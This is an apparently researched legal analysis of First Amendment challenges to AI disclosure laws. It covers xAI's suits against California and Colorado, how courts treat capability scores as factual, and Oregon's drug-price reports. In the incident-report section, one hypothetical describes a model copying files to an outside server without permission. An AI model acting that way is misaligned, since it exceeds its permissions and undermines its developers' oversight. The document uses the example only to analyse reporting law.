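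LASST argues that xAI has confused technical bias with political bias. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about Sundays, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. Both models are biased in the engineering sense without reflecting an editorial view.

It is less convincing when it says there is no controversy about why developers clean data. A company may remove racist or sexual material from its datasets, and explaining that choice starts to look like the content moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp.* These two explanations are probably the most vulnerable part of AB 2013.

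The brief also challenges xAI's account of the harm. The complaint called the burden "onerous and economically devastating", but xAI had already posted its summary, and LASST notes that the company was recently valued at $250 billion. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients in arguing about trade secrets. California's supporters have adopted the comparison because laws already require many ingredient lists. Swift describes the dispute as whether the disclosure is more like the recipe for Coca-Cola or the label on a cereal box.

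Two other briefs supported the state on July 22. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued for a relaxed standard of review for laws that improve the flow of accurate information about commercial products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* case page. Its position matters because free speech groups have not always sided with the state on disclosure laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged strict scrutiny in *X Corp.*

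A group of AI researchers and two policy organizations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, argued that training data can hide personal information, illegal material or the answers to tests developers use to compare models. People can't reliably detect such problems "from model outputs alone", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The argument would apply only partly to capability reports, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. But they generally can't test it before release or with its safeguards switched off.

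### The November argument

At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. Her question addressed the main weakness xAI had identified. It does not show how she will vote, since judges often press hardest on the side they lean toward, to see whether they can write a workable rule.

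*Sanchez* had supplied one possible answer nine days earlier, when it let California require companies to disclose facts about their own operations but not contested judgments. Most of AB 2013 fits within that limit, because a developer knows where it got its data and whether it paid. The rule would also exclude Judge Smith's example of managers' political affiliations, which have nothing to do with how a company operates.

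The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the trial court case until the appeal is over.

The Supreme Court could also undermine the result through the Oregon case, *Stolfi*. In June it asked for the federal government's views on the Oregon law, which is a sign of interest. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, writes that the Court makes such requests in only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. If the Court took the case and reversed, Bernal's finding that the training summaries are commercial speech would lose its main support. LASST argues that the finding could also rest on the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decisions about cell phones and sugary drinks, but those would be vulnerable too if the Court adopted xAI's narrow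 definition of commercial speech.

### What each outcome would mean for safety reports

A win for xAI would carry over to safety reports more easily than a win for California, because the training summaries are about as purely factual as a compelled report can be. If the First Amendment bars a state from asking how many data points a company used, a requirement to report the company's views on catastrophic risk would be much harder to defend. But a ruling that a state may ask for the number of data points would not establish that it may ask for a forecast.

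California could win narrowly if the panel holds only that xAI's evidence was too general to justify an injunction. AI developers would learn little from that ruling about other laws. The panel might instead rule more broadly that information about a publicly available model is commercial speech because customers can use it to compare products. That would help a state defend a law requiring the cyberattack score. Developers would have a weaker trade-secret claim over the score than over a list of data sources, because the score need not reveal how they built the model.

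If the panel also held that *Zauderer* governs, a state defending a published score would no longer have to prove that its rule is closely tailored, but it would still have to convince the court that a score is as factual as a description of datasets. If the panel kept applying *Central Hudson*, a state would need separate evidence to defend each safety law, and the result could be as uncertain as Bernal's "distinct possibility" suggests.

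Even the broadest win for California would leave two questions open. The first is whether a state can compel developers to state judgments about risk. AB 2013 doesn't require any such judgments, so the panel has no reason to decide this, and *Sanchez* suggests that states often can't compel them. The second is whether California can require risk summaries for models that a developer keeps internal, since AB 2013 covers only systems that the public can use.

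A broad win for xAI could subject nearly every public disclosure duty in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to strict scrutiny. Benjamin Rashkovich, one of the lawyers who wrote LASST's brief, told Transformer that xAI arguably opposes all government disclosure requirements for AI, but he expected the courts to lean toward California. A spokesperson for another group backing the state called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". Both have an interest in the result, but *Sanchez* has since made their prediction more plausible. *Sanchez* treated emissions reports as commercial speech without requiring that the company already be advertising, so the panel would struggle to hold that compelled disclosures are commercial only when it is.

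xAI could more plausibly win on narrower grounds. The panel could object only to the two topics that require developers to explain their purposes. That ruling would not affect the disclosure of test scores, but it would threaten the parts of SB 53 that require reasons, such as the justification a developer must publish when it changes its safety framework. The panel could instead hold that California had not shown that such vague summaries benefit consumers. A state defending a safety law could answer that its main interest is preventing mass casualties, which does not depend on what consumers learn.

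Transformer suggests that a ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other AI transparency laws less. This seems right for trade secrets, because SB 53 lets developers redact them and AB 2013 has no comparable clause. It is less clear for vagueness. Bernal accepted the phrase "high-level summary" in AB 2013 largely because twelve specific topics follow it, and SB 53 has no such list for its summaries of risk assessments.

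xAI itself has published the sort of documents that the frontier laws require. LASST's brief cites the company's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, and its frontier AI framework, dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. These publications do not waive its right to object to a mandate, but they would make it harder for the company to argue that writing such documents is an intolerable burden.

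### The suit against Colorado

xAI opened a second case on April 9, 2026, against Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* reports. As enacted in 2024, the act deals with "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It requires developers of those systems to publish a statement on how they manage known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and to tell the attorney general when they discover that a system has caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so.

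A compelled speech claim against duties like Colorado's is closer to a challenge to the frontier safety laws than the claim against AB 2013 is. Under AB 2013, a developer can look up when it collected a dataset, but under Colorado's law it has to judge which future harms are reasonably foreseeable, much as it does in a catastrophic risk assessment. But discrimination is a more politically charged subject than cyberattacks or biological weapons, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination as well as how likely it is. A ruling against Colorado on that ground would give states defending safety reports a way to distinguish their laws, but a ruling against compelled risk judgments in general would not.

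## Is an evaluation result "purely factual and uncontroversial"?

*Zauderer*'s lenient standard applies only to statements that are both "purely factual" and "uncontroversial." A test score is probably purely factual if the developer reports the test conditions with it. Whether the score is also uncontroversial is harder to predict, because courts have given that word at least three meanings. A developer's opinion about how dangerous its model is would probably fail both requirements.

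No court appears to have applied the phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial" to an AI capability score. Judge Bernal came closest when he suggested that California's training-data summaries might qualify. The Supreme Court has never defined the phrase, so lower courts have worked out its meaning mostly in disputes over warnings about phones, weedkiller, food and cigarettes. The government usually writes those warnings, whereas an AI developer writes its own report, so the comparison is imperfect.

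### What a score states

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes in its system card that its model "can break into company networks 60% of the time". That claim goes well beyond the test, in which the model reached one protected server in six of ten attempts. The result depends on several choices the developer made.

The developer chose the test, a copied network with particular weaknesses, and the model might fail every time against a better-defended network. The developer also chose the scoring rule, and different rules can produce different but accurate scores for the same model. If the model has a 60% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a developer that counts single attempts will report about 60%. A developer that gives the model three tries and counts any success will report about 94%, because the chance of three failures in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

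The developer also decided how much effort to put into elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's ability. Testers can give a model more time, better tools or clearer instructions, and each may raise the score. Ten failures would therefore show only that these testers, with these tools, did not get the model to reach that server, while six successes prove that it can.

Chance matters too. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

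An accurate statement of an evaluation result gives both the model's score and the test conditions. A car's fuel economy rating also depends on test conditions, but carmakers follow an official procedure, so buyers can compare ratings without reading the conditions. The frontier laws let AI developers choose their own tests. A law that required only the score could therefore make a developer publish something misleading. The developer would have a much weaker objection if the law let it describe the conditions.

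### Why literal truth is not enough

In *CTIA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered a Berkeley, California, ordinance that required shops to give phone buyers a short notice. The notice stated that phones must meet federal guidelines on exposure to radio-frequency radiation "to assure safety", that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than the guidelines allowed, and that the manual explained how to use the phone safely. CTIA, a wireless industry group, called the notice inflammatory and argued that nobody had proved phones dangerous.

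Judge William Fletcher found each sentence of the notice true. He acknowledged that a true statement can mislead but thought this notice did not. "RF radiation" was the regulators' own term, manufacturers already had to put the same information in their manuals, and shops could add any explanation they liked. He called the lack of proof of danger "beside the point" because federal regulators had known about it when they set the guidelines.

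Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought this method "misses the forest for the trees". She reasoned that because the notice began and ended with references to safety, customers would think it was dangerous to carry a phone in a pocket. But regulators had set the limit about 50 times below the level at which laboratory animals showed harm, and Berkeley offered no evidence that exceeding it was unsafe.

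Four years later, another panel read a warning much as Friedland had. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic" to humans, so the state had to list it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed with IARC, as did regulators in the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere.

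In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that California could not require the warning for glyphosate. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that "known" had a technical legal meaning that shoppers would not guess. None of the four rewordings California offered qualified for *Zauderer* review.

The last version of the warning dropped "known". It reported IARC's classification and the EPA's contrary conclusion, and said that "other authorities have made similar determinations" and that many factors affect "your potential risk". Callahan accepted that each statement might be true, but she found the warning misleading, partly because of the word "risk". IARC had found only that glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, which is a hazard, and no regulator had found a risk, meaning a likelihood of cancer at the levels people actually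 encounter. Judge Mary Schroeder objected in dissent that the majority had judged the warning's overall message instead of its content.

A capability score resembles a hazard finding because it shows what a model can do in a test, not how likely anyone is to suffer harm. But SB 53 requires results as part of a summary of "catastrophic risk" assessments. A developer could argue that readers will take a plain score under that heading to mean the model poses a catastrophic risk, even if every word is accurate. The argument seems weaker than it was for glyphosate, because the developer writes the summary and can explain the difference between capability and risk at any length.

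### Three meanings of "uncontroversial"

The narrowest reading of "uncontroversial" comes from an earlier opinion in the Berkeley phone case, which held that the word refers to whether the disclosure is accurate, "not to its subjective impact on the audience" (Tushnet 2017, *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley, No. 16-15141*). On this reading the word adds almost nothing to "purely factual", and a properly described score would pass easily. But the Supreme Court vacated that opinion in 2018 and told the panel to reconsider it in light of *NIFLA*, which had treated a factual notice about abortion services as controversial.

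The Ninth Circuit later adopted a stricter version of the accuracy test in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), under which a serious scientific dispute over a claim makes the claim controversial. The case concerned Proposition 65 warnings about acrylamide in food. According to *Wheat Growers*, the EPA, IARC and the US National Toxicology Program each placed acrylamide in some category of carcinogen, while the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies disagreed. The court held that this "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources" made the warning controversial.

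California then wrote more cautious acrylamide warnings, but the trial judge's 2025 ruling covered those too, according to Covington's *California's Prop 65 Warnings for Dietary Acrylamide Deemed Unconstitutional* (2025). The judge found the warnings misleading and controversial because they described acrylamide in food as carcinogenic to humans "despite vigorous scientific debate," as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *District Court Issues Permanent Injunction Enjoining Enforcement of Prop 65 Warning Requirements*. California appealed in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *Trial Court Strikes Down California's Prop 65 Acrylamide Warning Requirements*.

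Applied to AI, this rule would treat a test result differently from an interpretation of it. Experts could all agree that the model reached the server six times but reasonably disagree about whether this shows that it endangers real networks. A required statement that the model "has dangerous cyber capabilities" might therefore count as controversial. Scientists also have little time to reach a consensus about a new model. Callahan acknowledged that waiting for evolving science to settle can be risky, but she considered the uncertainty a reason for stronger First Amendment protection.

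More outside testing could make the state's position harder to defend. If a second evaluator ran a different test and recorded two successes in ten, the developer could point to a disagreement between reputable sources. Each result would be true of its own test, but a judge might treat the difference as a scientific dispute. Some supporters of the glyphosate warning feared that companies would manufacture disputes to escape disclosure rules. The majority conceded that this worry "may have some validity" but was not convinced that anyone had manufactured the glyphosate dispute.

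A broader meaning of "uncontroversial" concerns the subject of the statement. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, adopted it alongside the accuracy test in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), a case about eleven new cigarette warnings with graphic pictures. Under the court's definition, a factual statement is controversial if its truth "is not settled or is overwhelmingly disproven", or if its subject by nature raises a "live, contentious political" dispute (quoted in a 2026 brief by the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business law firm). The cigarette warnings passed this test, but the Fifth Circuit later upheld a delay of them on the unrelated ground that the Food and Drug Administration had probably exceeded its statutory authority (Law360, *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*).

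A test of controversy based on a report's subject could be the greatest legal threat to mandatory AI safety reports. Politicians argue about how dangerous AI is and whether to regulate it, so a developer could say that any report on catastrophic risk has a politically contentious subject. The state would answer that a cyberattack score is about network security, on which the parties barely disagree. The outcome could depend on how broadly a judge describes the subject.

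The Ninth Circuit has so far refused to treat a purely factual statement as controversial merely because someone can tie it to a controversial issue. In *CTIA*, Fletcher wrote that the abortion notice was controversial because it "took sides in a heated political controversy" and forced clinics to convey a message at odds with their mission. People also disagree about phone radiation, but Berkeley's notice did not make shops take a side.

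Two rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, help show when a required statement takes a side. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), the full court upheld labels that told shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The rule let sellers write "harvested" instead of "slaughtered", so the court did not have to decide whether the connotations of "slaughtered" made the label controversial.

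The conflict minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), reached the opposite result. Armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo were funding themselves through mining, so Congress made companies investigate the sources of certain minerals in their products. Some companies then had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority thought this phrase made a company confess moral responsibility for a war. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, partly because the law defined the phrase and companies could explain it. The court struck down the required description but left the rest of the reporting duty in place.

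The Seventh Circuit, which would hear an appeal over Illinois's law, made a similar distinction in 2006. It rejected a requirement that shops put an "18" label on video games that Illinois defined as sexually explicit, because that definition was far more a matter of opinion than whether a product contains a particular chemical.

Reporting a score of six in ten looks more like printing a country-of-origin label, because the developer does not have to accept blame or adopt the state's view of AI. A required label such as "not found to be safe" would look much more like the conflict minerals statement. SB 53 requires no such label, although it makes developers organize their reports around the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

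Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be following an unstated rule, under which they are more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that simply tell users how it works. A high cyberattack score tells users how a model works and also implies that it is harmful. A security company might read the score as a recommendation, while the public would probably read it as a warning.

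### Whether *Zauderer* reaches beyond deception

Some judges would limit *Zauderer* to corrections of misleading advertising, which would exclude even a plain evaluation score. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit and held that a substantial government interest in public health and safety is enough. The court cited the D.C. Circuit's ruling on meat labels and decisions from the First, Second and Sixth Circuits.

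The Second Circuit covers New York, so its decisions would matter in a challenge to the RAISE Act. It has applied *Zauderer* to labels on products containing mercury and to calorie counts in chain restaurants. A calorie count is a fairly good analogy for a capability score, since both are product measurements that the seller might prefer not to advertise. But AI capabilities have no common unit, unlike calories and emissions.

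Even some Ninth Circuit judges reject the broad reading. *Wheat Growers* calls it "itself controversial in this Circuit" and cites several of them. One, Jacqueline Nguyen, wrote in 2019 that the Supreme Court had recently declined an opportunity to extend *Zauderer* beyond deceptive speech. Her 2026 majority opinion in *Sanchez*, the climate disclosure case, left open whether *Zauderer* applied.

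In the conflict minerals case, the D.C. Circuit set a different limit, confining *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. A system card on a developer's website is not obviously either, although it may be one click away from a page that sells access to the model. A risk summary sent only to a state agency would fit even less well.

The Fifth Circuit may rule on *Zauderer*'s reach in *American Beverage Association v. Paxton*, in which four industry groups sued over a Texas law that requires a warning on food and drink containing any of 44 listed ingredients. The label must say that the product contains an ingredient "not recommended for human consumption" by the authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The requirement applies to labels that companies develop or copyright from January 1, 2027.

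Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the requirement on February 11, 2026. In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he found that strict scrutiny probably applied because Texas had dictated the message word for word. He refused to apply *Zauderer* because the warning was not uncontroversial and because it fell outside the "narrow category" of speech that the test covers. He barely explained either reason, perhaps because Texas had cited *Zauderer* without arguing for its lenient test.

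Later in the order, Albright wrote that he was "not persuaded" at this stage that the warning's language was false or misleading. A required statement can therefore lose *Zauderer*'s protection without being untrue. He added that the law would also fail intermediate scrutiny. Texas had a substantial interest in health, but it had not tried its own advertising campaign or shown that one would be ineffective.

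Texas has appealed, and it now argues that *Zauderer* does apply. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to advertising, and that an ingredient list required by federal law is not advertising. It also argues that the warning is uninformative because a shopper would not learn which ingredient or country it refers to, and "not recommended" could mean that a country had banned the ingredient, advised against it, or merely never endorsed it. According to the brief, Texas concedes that it has not established that each ingredient is dangerous.

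The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a disclosure required by the government is controversial whenever it aims to discourage customers from buying a product. That rule would make almost any unflattering safety disclosure controversial, and it seems hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's decision upholding the cigarette warnings. The foundation says the court should not extend that decision, because the decision's definition of "controversial" relies partly on the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the Texas social media law, and the Supreme Court has since vacated that ruling.

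Web and news searches found no Fifth Circuit ruling as of early December 2026. A ruling would not bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to the three frontier AI laws. But if the Fifth Circuit confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, it would openly disagree with several other circuits, making Supreme Court review more likely. A trade group has already petitioned the Supreme Court, citing a circuit split over compelled commercial speech, according to *CRN Supreme Court Petition Notes Circuit Courts' Split In Compelled Commercial Speech* (Spicer, 2026).

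A ruling against Texas on narrower grounds would be less of a threat to AI reporting requirements. The Texas warning is vague and written entirely by the state, whereas an AI developer writes its own report, giving a specific capability score and the test conditions.

### Seven statements from an imaginary system card

The table below sorts seven invented statements, which continue the cyberattack example, under the Ninth Circuit's approach, on the assumption that a law requires the developer to publish each one. The answers are predictions by analogy, since no court has ruled on statements like these.

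| Statement | Purely factual? | Uncontroversial? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model reached the protected server in six of ten attempts." | Yes, if the conditions appear with it | Probably. Nobody disputes the count, and it takes no side |
| "Each attempt allowed 200 steps and standard hacking tools, with safeguards off." | Yes. The test logs can confirm it | Yes |
| "The model performs at the level of a skilled human expert." | Doubtful. It depends on the task and on who counts as an expert | Doubtful. Specialists could dispute the comparison |
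| "The model is below our threshold for autonomous attacks." | Yes if the threshold is a number; otherwise partly a judgment | Probably, unless readers would take it as a claim that the model is safe |
| "The model cannot take over a well-defended network." | No. Failed attempts do not prove inability | Doubtful. Other testers might succeed |
| "The chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe this year is below 1 in 1,000." | No. It is a forecast based on assumptions | Probably not. Experts would disagree about the assumptions |
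| "The remaining risk is acceptable, so we are releasing the model." | Only the release is a fact | No. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable |

The developer could easily fix the comparison with experts by writing that four of nine professional security testers reached the server within a day, and that the model's successful attempts took about two hours each. Readers could then decide whether that amounts to expert performance.

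Whether the threshold statement is purely factual depends on how the developer's framework defines the threshold. If the threshold is eight successes in ten, a score of six is below it as a matter of arithmetic. If the threshold is "meaningful help to a capable attacker", someone has to decide what is meaningful and who is capable. Even a numerical result can be falsely reassuring. The confidence interval for six in ten reaches 83%, so the model's true success rate could be above the 80% threshold.

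The catastrophe forecast has the same weakness as the SB 261 climate reports, which the Ninth Circuit considered partly speculative. A year without a catastrophe will not show whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. A developer could accurately report that a particular calculation produced the figure, but the calculation would still depend on guesses about attackers.

A state might try to rescue the last statement by treating it as a report of the developer's own conclusion, as in "we judged the risk acceptable". That sentence would be literally true of a company that had reached that conclusion. The glyphosate case suggests that attribution alone is not enough, because IARC really had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. But the glyphosate sellers had to repeat a view they rejected, while the developer would be reporting its own. It could hardly complain that the state had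 made it argue for the other side. Its better objection is that the state had forced it to give an opinion at all, which was much of the problem with the social media reports in *X Corp.*

### What a factual rewording loses

Consider a harder statement, "The risk that this model will enable a large-scale cyberattack is low." A developer could replace it with test results:

> With safeguards off, the model reached the protected server in six of ten attempts on an undefended network and in none of ten on a defended one. With safeguards on, it refused 97 of 100 requests to begin the attack. Each attempt was limited to 200 steps.

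Under Fletcher's sentence-by-sentence method, this version would probably count as purely factual, because anyone with the logs could check each sentence and none of them mentions risk. Under Callahan's approach, the developer could still object that the state's choice of required results conveyed a disputed overall message, but its case would be weaker than against the original sentence.

The new version leaves readers to work out what the results mean, and they could easily get it wrong. For example, they might not realize that a 97% refusal rate gives an attacker who makes 100 requests about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if each request has an independent 3% chance of getting through. A developer that called the risk low would presumably have considered repeated attempts, how many people might try, how closely the defended network resembled a real one, and how much damage an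 attack could do.

The rewording also hides what the developer believes. A developer that thinks the risk is high may be making a false or misleading statement under SB 53 if it calls the risk low, but it could publish the test results without saying anything untrue.

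## Does it matter that a report goes to a regulator, as incident reports do?

It probably matters, but the courts have not settled how much. A critical safety incident report goes to a state office and is exempt from public-records requests. Filing one doesn't require a developer to tell its customers anything, so it seems a smaller imposition than a forced public statement.

Judge Lucy Koh gave the fullest judicial discussion of the difference in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices that Judge Bernal relied on in the AI training-data case. She argued for a lenient rule on reports to government but decided the case without adopting it.

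### Oregon's drug price reports

Oregon passed the law, HB 4005, in 2018. It requires a manufacturer to report to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services when the price of a prescription drug rose by 10% or more over the previous calendar year, if the drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply or for a shorter course of treatment. Much of the report consists of figures, such as the drug's sales revenue, profit, manufacturing and marketing costs, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad.

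The manufacturer must also report the factors that contributed to the increase. The department's regulation expanded this to require a "narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision. The department posts the reports on its website but withholds trade secrets unless it finds that the public interest requires disclosure.

PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, brought a facial challenge to Oregon's law in December 2019, and Judge Michael Mosman ruled for PhRMA in 2024. He accepted that the reports were commercial speech but refused to apply *Zauderer*, because manufacturers had to justify themselves on a controversial subject. He found that the law failed *Central Hudson* because Oregon had not shown that it would advance the state's goals. The Ninth Circuit reversed on August 26, 2025, splitting two to one on the First Amendment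 claim.

### Two approaches to reports filed with government

A direct disclosure requirement, which makes a company tell its customers or the public something, faces strict scrutiny unless the required speech is commercial. Koh found it "less clear" how to analyze a government reporting requirement, which makes the company tell an agency, and compared two approaches.

PhRMA wanted the court to treat the two kinds of law the same way, so that every report to an agency would face strict scrutiny unless its content was commercial speech. Koh called this the "presumptively strict" approach. Oregon proposed applying strict scrutiny only if a report forces the company to make a political or ideological statement, which Koh called the "potentially strict" approach.

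Suppose the developer must tell the state that on March 3 its model copied files to an outside server without permission. Under Oregon's approach, strict scrutiny would not apply, because a date and an event are not ideology. Under PhRMA's approach, the state would first have to show that the report was commercial speech, and if it couldn't, a court would probably strike down the law.

Koh preferred Oregon's approach, partly because two other federal appeals courts had taken it. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer had omitted information about who was paying him from a tax form for reporting cash transactions. The Eighth Circuit held that the form did not compel speech in the constitutional sense, because he only had to give the government information and not "disseminate publicly a message with which he disagrees". In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected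 to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The manager could ask the SEC to keep the holdings secret, but it might then have to describe its investment strategy and explain how publication would hurt it. The D.C. Circuit upheld that requirement under a test close to rational basis review.

*Sindel* concerned a form that went to the tax authorities, and the D.C. Circuit ruled only on what the manager had to tell the SEC in confidence, because it thought the challenge to publication was premature. Neither decision fits Oregon's law exactly, since Oregon posts most of what it receives, but both fit AI incident reports better.

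For reports that the government later publishes, Koh turned to *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court's decision on charity fundraising. North Carolina had made professional fundraisers tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court struck down this requirement under strict scrutiny. But it suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, which would inform the public "without burdening a speaker with unwanted speech". Koh inferred that the Court did not regard requiring fundraisers to file the figure with the state as presumptively unconstitutional, even though the figure would become public either way.

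She also thought that the tests for commercial speech did not suit regulatory filings. Filings fit the *Bolger* factors badly, since they are not advertisements and companies normally write them because the law requires it. If judges applied the factors strictly, a state would find it easier to make a drugmaker announce its price increases in every television commercial than to make it list them in a yearly report. The tax return on which American charities describe their finances and achievements would probably face strict scrutiny too, because neither the charities nor the information is commercial.

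Koh did not specify which test should apply to a report with no political or ideological statement. The D.C. Circuit used something close to rational basis review, but the Tenth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny in a 2000 case about fundraising consultants' filings. Even if a court accepted Oregon's approach, a state might therefore still have to produce some evidence that its reports were useful.

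### What the Ninth Circuit actually decided

The main obstacle was *NetChoice*, in which the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports on risks to children. Koh answered that strict scrutiny applied there because businesses had to give subjective opinions on a fraught question, and that such reports would face strict scrutiny under Oregon's approach too. She added that the court had discussed confidentiality only briefly, to reject California's argument that the First Amendment did not apply to government filings at all.

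This is a plausible reading of the result in *NetChoice*, but it fits the reasoning less well. Judge Smith asked whether those reports were commercial speech and went through the *Bolger* factors, which he would not have needed to do under Oregon's approach.

Koh then wrote that the panel did not "need to fully resolve" whether precedent required PhRMA's approach, because Oregon won under either approach. The lenient rule for government reports is therefore not the holding. The panel held that the drug reports were commercial speech, because they gave buyers economic information about particular products on the market, and that the law passed the *Central Hudson* test. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

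Under *Central Hudson*, Oregon did not have to prove that its law lowered prices. Oregon said it wanted to help buyers negotiate, and it was a large buyer itself. In 2022 it spent more than $1.3 billion on drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs. Koh thought it "common sense" that publishing information about prices and costs would help buyers. She also counted in the law's favor that the state, rather than the manufacturer, published the information, which left manufacturers free to tell the public whatever they liked.

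The narrative about price increases was the hardest part to defend because companies had to give reasons. Koh replied that a company can state the factors it considered "as a matter of historical fact" without giving an opinion. Oregon had told the court that a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough.

### Judge Bea's objections

In a partial dissent, Judge Carlos Bea agreed that Oregon could probably demand prices, revenue and how long a drug had been on sale. He would have applied strict scrutiny to the rest, including costs, profits and the reasons for a price increase. Someone buying a Ford pickup, he wrote, does not expect the dealer to reveal management's forecasts of tariffs or its estimates of competitors' prices. He thought *X Corp.* controlled the case, because that decision had treated a company's "opinions about and reasons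 for" its terms of service as noncommercial speech.

Bea dismissed Koh's discussion of government reports as dicta, meaning remarks unnecessary to the result. The Ninth Circuit sometimes treats well-reasoned dicta as binding, and he wrote partly to prevent this. In his view, *Sindel* concerned tax collection, which is essential to government, and *Full Value Advisors* concerned a company asking a regulator for a favor, which therefore had to support its request. He read *Riley* as a case about prices, since the share of donations a fundraiser keeps is what it charges for its work.

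He also feared that a lenient rule would create a loophole. A state that could not make a company publish a statement could instead order the company to send it to an agency, and then put it online. This objection is strong against laws like Oregon's but much weaker against a report that the agency must keep confidential.

While the appeal was pending, Oregon amended its regulation to ask for the narrative "voluntarily". The statute still requires manufacturers to report the factors behind an increase, so neither the majority nor Bea thought the amendment changed anything.

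### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). PhRMA filed its petition on February 20, 2026. The case name now includes O'Day because he is the department's new director. On June 22, the justices asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court. Morgan, a lawyer who openly hopes PhRMA will win, cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70% to 75% of the cases in which it asks for those views. No reply from the Solicitor General had been found by early December, though the government may have filed one.

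Besides the question about reports on specific products, the petition raises the question of whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations that their trade secrets will stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog.

The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit declined to choose between the two approaches and applied the ordinary definition of commercial speech. It also says a law about the price of a physical product in a long-regulated industry has little to do with hypothetical rules for artificial intelligence. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) argues instead that the court invented a new test for anything "product-specific", and points out that a judge has already applied it to AI in *xAI v. Bonta*.

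Oregon is right about the choice between approaches. PhRMA is right that the decision has influenced cases beyond drugs, but it overstates the AI ruling when it says Bernal upheld California's training-data law. He only refused to block it for now. PhRMA also has some basis for calling the test new, because Koh found the drug reports commercial even though she acknowledged that government filings fit the traditional tests badly.

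If the Supreme Court takes the case, it could rule only on what counts as commercial speech and leave open whether filing a report differs from publishing one. If it treated filings and public statements the same, states would lose their best argument for incident reports. A ruling that adopted Oregon's approach would probably make incident reports the safest of the substantive duties in the frontier AI laws.

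### How incident reports would fare

*Stolfi* came out the same way under either approach. For AI incident reports, the choice of approach could decide the case.

Under Oregon's approach, California would be in a strong position because the developer tells a state office what happened and when, without having to repeat a slogan or address the public. xAI has argued that California's training-data law is worse than Oregon's because AI developers must publish their summaries directly. It would be awkward for a company making that argument to claim that a confidential filing is just as bad.

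Under PhRMA's approach, confidentiality could make the reporting requirement harder for the state to defend. Koh found the drug reports commercial partly because they reached buyers, but buyers don't see California incident reports. If the incident involves stolen model weights, or a model the developer uses only internally, the report may not describe anything on sale. A court could then call it noncommercial and apply strict scrutiny, even though a public version of the same report might have qualified for a less demanding test.

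California could use Bea's argument that a statement's content, not its audience, makes it commercial. In his view, a price increase is commercial information whether it appears in an advertisement or a filing. On that reasoning, an account of how a commercially available model misbehaved would be product information even if only officials read it. The argument would not help with reports about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

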